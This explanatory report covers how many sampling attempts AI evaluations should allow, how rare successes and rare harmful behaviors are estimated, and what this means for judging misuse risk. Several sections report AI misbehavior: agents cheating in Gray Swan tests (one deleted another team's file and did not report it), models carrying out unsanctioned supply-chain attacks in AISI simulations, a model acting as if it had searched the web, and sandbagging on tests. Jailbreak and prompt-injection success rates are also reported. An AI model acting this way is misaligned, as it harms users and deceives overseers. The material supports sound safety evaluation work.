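AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so one success in a thousand attempts may come entirely from checking guesses against the answer key. Selecting one attempt out of a thousand supplies about ten bits of information, a tiny part of what is needed to specify a long formal proof. Many different texts may prove the same theorem, which raises b, the chance that a blind guess succeeds, but b remains far too small for guessing to work.

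The split depends on the choice of guesser, and anything the model memorized counts toward the model's share. Measuring selection in bits also obscures how much sampling it takes, because each additional bit doubles the average number of attempts needed.

### Pythia-160M on MATH

Pythia-160M is a good test of these replies. Its coverage on 128 MATH problems rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. That value of k is within the practical limit, since researchers made that many attempts.

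Pythia's result compares poorly with guessing. Yona and colleagues' list of 1,000 common answers covers 73% of the problems. Picking an entry from that list takes at most 10 bits of information, while picking out a success that occurs once in 10,000 attempts takes about 13. If just one of the 128 problems has the answer 2, a program that always answers 2 scores 0.78%, nearly three times Pythia's success rate on single attempts.

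The 57% is therefore no evidence that Pythia can do the mathematics in most of the problems it "solved". It doesn't show that Pythia can't, either, because there could be a few sound solutions among the guesses. Changing the numbers in those problems would help to find them. If the right answer changed from 2 to 17, a model that favors 2 as an answer would stop succeeding, while one that did the calculation would still succeed occasionally.

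### Base models as simulators

A low success rate can also have causes other than difficulty. A base model learns to continue text, and its training data includes work by experts, confused students and people who are joking. On one view, it is best understood as a simulator of many kinds of writer. If a prompt reads like a post on a homework forum, a wrong answer may be an accurate prediction of what comes next.

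People who hold this view distinguish the model, as a simulator, from the characters it produces. To them, the model is like the laws of physics, and the writer it imitates is like a student whose brain those laws govern. A student failing an algebra exam doesn't show that the laws of physics are bad at algebra. Similarly, a poor answer need not show the limit of what the model can produce.

Suppose that a prompt leads a base model to imitate an expert in 2% of attempts and a weak student in the rest. The imitated expert solves the problem 90% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time. The overall success probability is

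0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.019.

Another model might have the same 1.9% chance whoever it imitates, because the problem is hard for it. Repeated sampling with the original prompt gives both models the same coverage. A prompt that clearly comes from an expert's paper would raise the first model's success rate to about 90% and leave the other's at 1.9%. For the first model, the new prompt removes most of the need to select among samples, without revealing anything about the answer.

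This makes the simulator view testable, but the view can't explain every failure. If no prompt improves the results, there is little support for the claim that the model is only imitating someone incompetent. A prompt that says the author is brilliant also can't give the model knowledge it lacks. The view fits base models better than today's assistants, which are trained further to answer helpfully in a fairly consistent voice.

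### Can sampling prove presence but not absence?

Gwern (2020), a writer who experimented extensively with OpenAI's GPT-3, made the often-quoted remark that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In most cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Gwern eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

Repeated failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. A thousand failures limit the success rate to about 0.3% for one prompt and one group of settings, but another prompt might do better. Failures can still be strong evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that the planned tests would reveal the ability 80% of the time if it existed. If the model fails every test, the probability that it has the ability drops from 50% to about 17%, and tests more likely to reveal the ability would lower it further.

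A rare success is weaker evidence that a model has a capability if someone had to search for the prompt that produced it. Someone who tries 200 prompts five times each and reports the one success has made 1,000 attempts, even if they report only five. A prompt can also give away the answer. Researchers can address both issues by choosing the prompt on one group of problems and testing it on another.

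The relative weight of a success and a failure depends on how easy the task is to guess. Suppose a model with the ability would pass the tests 80% of the time and a model without it only one time in 1,000. A success then favors the ability by 800 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only 5 to 1, so Gwern's asymmetry holds. But in ten attempts at a four-option question, random guessing nearly always succeeds at least once, so a success is almost worthless as evidence. Ten failures practically rule out a model that answers correctly 90% of the time with that prompt.

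### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long faced the same difficulty with people and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim".

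Psychologists separate competence from performance by removing obstacles to performance. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing of gravity. When researchers showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone thinks we can more safely conclude that the competence is missing after a fair test of this kind.

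A short token limit or an unlucky random draw can make a language model fail at a task it is able to do. But such obstacles explain occasional failures much better than they explain 999 failures in 1,000 attempts. A single success in 1,000 looks like an accident unless the evaluator can identify an obstacle that caused the other attempts to fail.

By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". The conditions include the prompt, the temperature and the sampling method. A model counts as trying to add if addition explains its output better than copying, guessing or any other activity does, whether or not the model has intentions.

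To test whether a correct answer came from an attempt at the task, evaluators change the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but writing "plus" instead of "+" should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will still output 57 after the number changes, so its correct answer was a coincidence. Evaluators then discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task and calculate the success rate among the rest.

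Whether a rare success shows that a model can solve a problem depends heavily on what the failures look like. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 outputs continue an exam paper with more questions, and nine of the other ten solve the problem. The raw success rate is 0.9%, but the rate among real attempts is 90%. Ten attempts are thin evidence, and Harding and Sharadin warn against broad claims about a model that tries only on a narrow range of problems. If instead only one of the 1,000 outputs is correct and the other 999 are serious but wrong solutions, the model is not reliable under these conditions and does not yet count as able to solve the problem.

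The test is harder to apply when successes are rare. If a model's probability of success is p = 0.001, its answer may change between attempts at the same prompt, so the evaluator has to compare success rates instead of single answers.

The definition also leaves open whether repeated sampling counts as part of the conditions. If 10,000 attempts and a perfect checker are included, a model with p = 0.001 succeeds almost every time and looks reliable. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a model with especially complex software around it as a new model. On that reading, the model and checker together have the ability, but the model alone may not.

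### Occasional and reliable success

If a definition of capability requires reliability, one way to measure it is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a single problem with success rate p, this is p^k. The measure is associated with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools while interacting with a user.

Pass@k and pass^k can rank models in opposite orders. If one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, the first has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%, while the second scores 50% on both. The first is more useful to someone with a good checker, and the second to someone who knows which problems it can handle.

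The estimate of pass^k from n attempts with c successes counts subsets, as the one for pass@k does. The share of subsets of size k that contain only successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 8, the subset estimate of the chance that all k attempts succeed is 9/45, or 0.2. The shortcut of putting c/n = 0.9 into p^k gives 0.43. Over many tests of ten attempts, the subset estimate is right on average, but the shortcut is too high. If p really is 0.9, the true chance is 0.43 and the shortcut averages about 0.55.

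A low success rate on a long task may hide fairly reliable skills. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a whole run succeeds with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. The picture changes if a perfect checker examines each step and the model can redo a failed one:

| Tries allowed per step | Chance of finishing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
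| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 97% |

With unlimited tries at each step, the model needs 25 steps on average to finish. If the checker examines only complete runs, the model needs about 87 runs, or over 1,700 steps. The checker supplies about 6.4 bits of selection in both cases, but supplying 0.32 bits after each of 20 steps takes far fewer steps in total than supplying all 6.4 at the end.

This shortcut isn't available when a 1.2% success rate comes from one difficult idea, because there are no easier steps to check. Two models with identical coverage curves can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to reliable success. The calculation also assumes that failed steps do no lasting damage and that the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker accepts one in ten wrong steps, the chance of a fully correct run with unlimited tries drops to about 61%.

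### Retrying with feedback

Users of AI agents often explain what was wrong with an answer before the agent tries again. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. The Seq@K metric is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it sees its earlier attempts and feedback on each.

The study, from October 2026, covers 16 models and seven benchmarks. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the two scores start from the same point because there is no feedback before the first attempt. When Yen and colleagues compared only the gains from the second to fifth attempts, the correlation was −0.08, so a model's gain from fresh attempts was a poor predictor of its gain from feedback.

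With only 26 pairs, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. On some benchmarks, though, feedback greatly changed the gap between the best and worst models. On HumanEval Pro, a harder benchmark based on HumanEval, the gap was 10.8 percentage points when models had five independent attempts and 51.7 points when they received details of the failed tests. On AdvancedIF, which tests how well models follow complex instructions, feedback reduced the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7.

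On DKR, a set of tasks that require reasoning with specialist knowledge, coverage underestimated what models could do with feedback. Independent sampling solved at most about 14% of the tasks within five attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved half of them with feedback.

Much of this gain depended on what the feedback revealed. Yen and colleagues took the requirements a model missed on its first DKR attempt and measured the share it met in its best later attempt. The share was 36.5% with independent attempts, 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed, 36.8% with critiques from a model that had not seen the grading criteria, and 73.8% with critiques from one that had. A checker that selects an attempt also supplies information, but a critic that knows the criteria can supply much more each time. Success after such help shows that a model can use a correction, but is weaker evidence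 that it could have met the requirement alone.

Some models can improve their answers with very little feedback. When told only that its code had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher on two programming benchmarks than it did with independent attempts. Qwen3 Coder Flash, by contrast, resubmitted identical code in 48% of its programming revisions.

### Predicting success rates without sampling

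Evaluators would need fewer attempts if they could predict a model's chance of success before it answered. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine whether a confidence score matches p, the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. They call this capability calibration. Earlier work mostly compared the score with the correctness of one particular answer.

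The two targets differ because a single answer is either right or wrong. If p = 0.3, a prediction of 0.3 has zero squared error under the new definition. Its squared error against a single answer is 0.49 when the answer is right and 0.09 when it is wrong, which averages 0.21. In general, the average squared error against single answers exceeds the squared error against p by p(1 − p), the variance due to random sampling.

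One method trains a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts p from the numbers inside the network as it processes the question. The researchers compared it with a predictor that sees whether one sampled answer was right and sets p to 1 or 0 accordingly. The table shows the typical errors on MATH-500, taken as the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points:

| Model | One graded answer, pass@1 | Probe, pass@1 | One graded answer, pass@64 | Probe, pass@64 |
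|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 19 | 19 | 28 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 22 | 39 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 15 | 21 | 5 |

The probe predicted pass@1 about as well as one graded answer did, and it predicted pass@64 much better than one graded answer did. Part of its advantage on pass@64 probably comes from pass@64 being close to 100% on most of these problems, so a high prediction is usually close. The network's internal state contains information about p, but researchers needed measured success rates to extract it, so the result does not show that the model could report p itself.

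Asking a model to state its confidence tests self-prediction more directly. Yang and colleagues used stated confidence to divide a fixed number of attempts among questions, and solved more questions than when they divided the attempts equally. Using the probe to divide the attempts also solved more questions than an equal split.

Neither result shows that these methods can find rare successes. A probe that predicts zero for a problem with p = 0.001 has a squared error of one millionth, so training hardly penalizes the mistake. Yet with 1,000 attempts the model would solve that problem 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a problem with p = 0.00001. A predictor can have a very low average error and still fail to distinguish these two problems.

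## Judging danger from one attempt or many

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a user's chance of getting a working result may be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on how many attempts they can make and how well they can tell a success from a failure. A measure of danger therefore has to account for both factors.

### Cheap retries with a clear result

Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of attempts. An attacker who owns a copy of the software can test whether each attack works. At $2 per attempt, a budget of $500 pays for 250 attempts, and pass@250 is 1 − 0.98^250, or about 99.4%. The first success costs $100 on average. An evaluator who reported only a pass@1 of 2% would badly understate the danger from this attacker.

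The right k is the number of attempts the attacker can afford to make and check. If checking each attack costs $98 in expert time, the same $500 covers only five attempts, and the chance of success drops to about 10%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, similarly notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious users differ in how well they can assess a model's outputs and in how much computing power they have.

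Repeated requests can also get past safeguards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found this with several small open models.

### When pass@k overstates the danger

Now suppose that the attacker has no copy of the software and must attack a live system. If any failure alerts the defenders, who then close the hole, only the first attempt counts. The attacker's chance of success is the pass@1 of 2%, and a pass@250 of 99.4% would overstate it by a factor of about fifty.

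Most alarms are less reliable than this. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt raises the alarm, and suppose that the attacker continues until an attack works or the alarm goes off. An attempt fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so the chance of success before the alarm is

p + p(1 − p)(1 − d) + p[(1 − p)(1 − d)]² + … = p / [p + (1 − p)d].

With p = 0.02, the alarm makes a large difference even if it misses most failures:

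| Chance that a failed attempt raises the alarm | Chance of success before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 2% |

This formula has the same form as the one for the share of accepted answers that are correct when a checker makes mistakes. Both compare the chance of a rare success with the chance of something else that can happen on every failed attempt.

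Pass@k also overstates the danger when the user can't recognize a success. Someone who wants a laboratory procedure may lack the knowledge to judge one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the model has an 87% chance of writing at least one working procedure in 100 attempts. But if each procedure takes two months to test, the user can test only three in half a year, and the chance that at least one works is about 6%. Majority voting helps little with free text like this.

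Expensive attempts have a similar effect. Epoch AI budgeted $300 per attempt in its test on Erdős problems. At that price, a 2% success rate means an average cost of $15,000 per success. A criminal group might pay that for a valuable attack, but the cost rules out casual misuse.

These examples use the same p for every user, but real attackers differ in their chances of success. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, reports that 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and that 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If everyone had sent the average number and each message had had a 2.8% chance of success, practically all of the participants would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did, or 26%. Some people probably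 sent few messages, but skill and the choice of target must also have mattered. A per-attempt rate averaged over a crowd is therefore a poor guide to what one skilled attacker or one beginner could do.

### Many runs where any failure does harm

A company that uses an AI agent for routine work faces the reverse problem. It wants every run to go well, so it counts harmful events. If p is the chance of such an event in one run, the expected number in N runs is Np. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the pass@k formula applied to failures.

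Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat, which gives values for p. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray Swan Safety Tests*, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

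Gray Swan scores each model by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page and Faisal's article, under the assumption that every run has the same risk, independent of the other runs.

| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least once in 10 runs | At least once in 100 runs | Expected events in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
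| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | practically 100% | 80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 628 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the models tested, but a company that ran it 1,000 times on similar tasks should still expect about eight cases. After 87 runs, at least one case is more likely than not.

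The expected number of harmful outputs is close to the chance of at least one only when both are small. Angell and colleagues treat them as equal in an example with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%. The expected number is the better guide when harms add up, as with deleted files, while the chance of at least one matters more when a single event would be a catastrophe.

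An average over scenarios can also mislead a company whose work differs from the test. An average cheating rate of 0.8% could come from one scenario with a rate of 20% and 24 with a rate of zero. A company that ran only the risky task 1,000 times would see about 200 cases of cheating, while a company that ran only the others would see none.

The rates are uncertain. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, or 12 to 78 events in 1,000 runs. The intervals of models ranked next to each other may well overlap, but error could not plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

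Missed cases lower the measured rate. In its own tests, AISI uses a language model to check each run for cheating, and it calls the resulting figures lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor caught four cases in five and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.8% would correspond to a true rate of 1%.

The harm per event can change too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating at an unchanged rate could do more damage as models become more capable. The rate alone would not show this, since eight deleted files and eight attacks on other companies both count as eight events.

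A rate also depends on which protections are switched on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests of an earlier Astra model. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. AISI simulated all the actions and turned off the filters that normally block unauthorized cyber activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. That rate describes what the model attempts. If the filters stopped nine attacks in ten, a tenth of Np attacks would get through in N runs, on average.

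### Measuring rates before release

A company can estimate p for its own product by testing the new model on real user conversations. OpenAI researchers did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the released model would misbehave.

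This procedure makes one attempt at each of many conversations, which suits the estimate of an average rate.

After release, the researchers measured the real rates in the same way. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of those rates. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecast direction was right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had hardly changed.

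The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real product. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

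Direct sampling usually misses events expected to occur much less than once per test. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of containing one, but a billion real conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

One suggested remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens only in a type of conversation that makes up 0.1% of use, and occurs in one in 10,000 conversations of that type. Simulating 100,000 of these conversations would produce about ten failures, and multiplying the measured rate by 0.1% would give the overall rate. This method requires the evaluator to know in advance which types of conversation are risky.

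### Extending a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and elsewhere, take a different approach and use near-misses to forecast behaviors that never appeared in testing. They start from a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single output shows the behavior in question. This is the success probability p from earlier sections, with an unwanted behavior counted as the success.

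One output per query shows only whether the behavior occurred. An elicitation probability also distinguishes a query that produces the behavior once in 1,000 attempts from one that produces it once in a billion. If N queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_N each get one output, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than a small test did. The method estimates how much worse:

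1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test, from many sampled outputs or directly from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst query among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the line in step 3 approximately straight in the far tail.

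Setting the share to 1/n and solving for p gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks as a power of n. Brown and colleagues fitted a law of the same form to coverage, with attempts in place of queries.

An invented example shows what this implies. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 query has one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. Continuing this pattern gives:

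| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Sampling a single output for each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have missed the behavior. But the forecast is that a deployment with a million queries would include a query that produces it about once in 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted it to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time, because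 ordinary queries determined the shape of the curve's tail.

If a forecast of 1% for a query is off by a factor of ten, the true probability could be 0.1% or 10%, and 1,000 such queries would produce about one bad output or about 100. Some forecasts were much further off, since the average error over all the sizes was about fiftyfold (1.7 powers of ten).

Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation to find but is often tiny. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 whole answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only about 1.5-fold. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, where it forecast the highest probability of the bad choice with an average error of five percentage points.

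The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. This assumption will often be false, because people who want harmful answers adapt their requests to the model, and new products bring new kinds of use. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten queries, and a small test may contain none from the part of the distribution where the straight line applies. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only on query sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has measured elicitation probabilities for that many.

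### Reaching the tail in steps

Researchers can also study a rare behavior by approaching it gradually. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a technique that engineers use to estimate how often a structure will fail. They measure how often a model produces an extremely long or repetitive output, which wastes computation.

The method turns random numbers into prompts of about 40 tokens. It runs 1,000 of them, keeps the 100 with the longest outputs, and makes small random changes to those to get 900 new prompts whose outputs are at least as long. It then keeps the longest tenth of this new set and repeats the process until enough outputs pass the target length. Each step selects the top 10%, so the probability of reaching the target length is 0.1 raised to the number of completed steps, times the share of the last set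 that reaches it.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the longest tenth of outputs had at least 878 tokens. The next two steps raised this threshold to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of outputs exceeded 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate of such outputs is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 runs, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such output, too few to measure the rate. GPT-5.4, at an extra-high setting, exceeded 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts.

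Eshra and colleagues stress that these figures do not measure how often such events occur in real use. The prompts are artificial, and changing how they are generated can change the result by up to a factor of 100. The open model GPT-OSS-20B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 30.5% of prompts built with its own token data and on 1.8% of those built with another model's. The estimates agreed with ordinary random sampling on four configurations with open models, but that check did not cover the rarest events.

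The steps also require a measure that rises gradually towards the event. Output length is one such measure, because an output of 8,000 tokens is closer to the target than one of 800. For a sudden act such as deleting a shared file, an evaluator would first have to define what counts as being close. Jones and colleagues avoid this by using the probability of the behavior as the scale.

### How many attempts safety tests allow

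AI companies test whether their models could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI research itself, and publish the results when they release a model. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. People using a model for such research can often have it make several attempts and easily choose the best, so a single attempt understates how useful the model would be to them.

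Google DeepMind had also scored single attempts, and reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. It later recalculated the score for the same model with several attempts and got about 0.72. A reader would draw very different conclusions from the two scores.

Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved to succeed much more often. The evidence on training gives this some support. At a 10% success rate, a group of eight training attempts contains at least one success 57% of the time, so reinforcement learning has something to reinforce. But training sometimes makes rare solutions disappear, and ten attempts are an imprecise test of a 10% success rate. A task with that rate would pass only 65% of the time, and one with a 2% rate would still pass 18%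 of the time.

Choices other than the number of attempts can also hide an ability. Stein-Perlman also compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51 for the same model, though Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. On one group of cyber tests, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% by setting it up better. More attempts with a bad set-up might have recovered little of that difference.

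The companies did not reply in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, but one commenter argued that the problem matters less because the tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, which real work requires. The commenter reasoned that a high score already overstates a model's usefulness, so a somewhat low one does little harm. But the two errors may not cancel, because a task that takes an hour and has a measurable result needs little memory and is easy to attempt several times.

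Pass@1 is easier to justify for longer research tasks. A researcher can have a model write ten versions of a short program and keep the fastest, but if each attempt is an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a month, even a large company will not run ten to get one success. Tests of AI research ability therefore need to report at least two scores, one for a single attempt and one for as many attempts as a real team would pay for.

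One of the methods in AISI's protocol for bringing out a model's abilities is to generate several answers and choose the best. The protocol does not specify how many answers to generate. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

Gray Swan's tracker uses different numbers of attempts for different threats. For chemical and biological misuse, the score is the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Faisal reports that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". Since 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number, this probably means that 94.3% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. If every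 attempt were equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 17% chance.

Comparing 94.3% with 1.4% would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of protection. Allowing fifteen attempts is reasonable for prompt injection, because an attacker can easily plant the same text on many web pages. A single-attempt score suits a provider that blocks an account after one suspicious request, but it understates what a patient attacker could do where no one monitors requests.

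### Models that underperform on purpose

All these measures assume that a model performs as well in the test as it would elsewhere. But a model may have learned to do badly when tested, for example because poor results let it avoid restrictions or further training. Researchers call this sandbagging. In that case, even many attempts don't give an upper bound on what the model can do.

A run of failures puts an upper limit on a model's success probability only under the conditions of the test. If the model fails whenever it recognizes a test, its success probability in real use could be 80% even after a million failed test attempts. Majority voting, coverage curves and fitted forecasts have the same weakness because they use the same attempts.

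Repeated sampling can still expose imperfect sandbagging. Suppose a model recognizes a test in 99.9% of attempts, always fails when it does, and otherwise succeeds 80% of the time. Its measured success probability is 0.08% per attempt. A thousand attempts then have a 55% chance of including at least one success, and 5,000 have a 98% chance. If that success is valid, it shows that the model can do the task under some conditions, however many other attempts fail.

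Repeated sampling can get around a model's recognition that it is being tested only if that recognition varies between attempts. If something in the prompt reveals the test, the model may recognize it every time, in which case repeating the same prompt doesn't help. Changing the prompt is then more useful than making thousands of further attempts.

Tests tend to be easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it often cited obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

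This result shows that GPT-5.2 can identify tests when asked. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked, or that it did worse because of this. A monitor that checked the model's reasoning found explicit remarks about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases during alignment tests, and none during ability tests. The absence of remarks is only moderately reassuring, because a model could recognize a test without writing this down.

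Making tests look like real use removes some of the clues that a model is being tested. In the simulated conversations, all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real ones. This makes the method useful for testing ordinary misbehavior, but it is harder to apply to dangerous abilities because few real conversations contain a full cyberattack or weapons project from which to build a test.

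Evaluators can also train the model to show what it can do. Reinforcement learning may not teach the model anything if every attempt fails, but fine-tuning on correct solutions does not require the model to have succeeded first. Jones and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways to search for a rare behavior, but warn that such searches can miss the behavior or produce behavior too rare to occur in practice. If a model solves the tasks after fine-tuning on a handful of solutions, it probably had most of the ability already, whereas success after thousands of solutions may come from the training itself.
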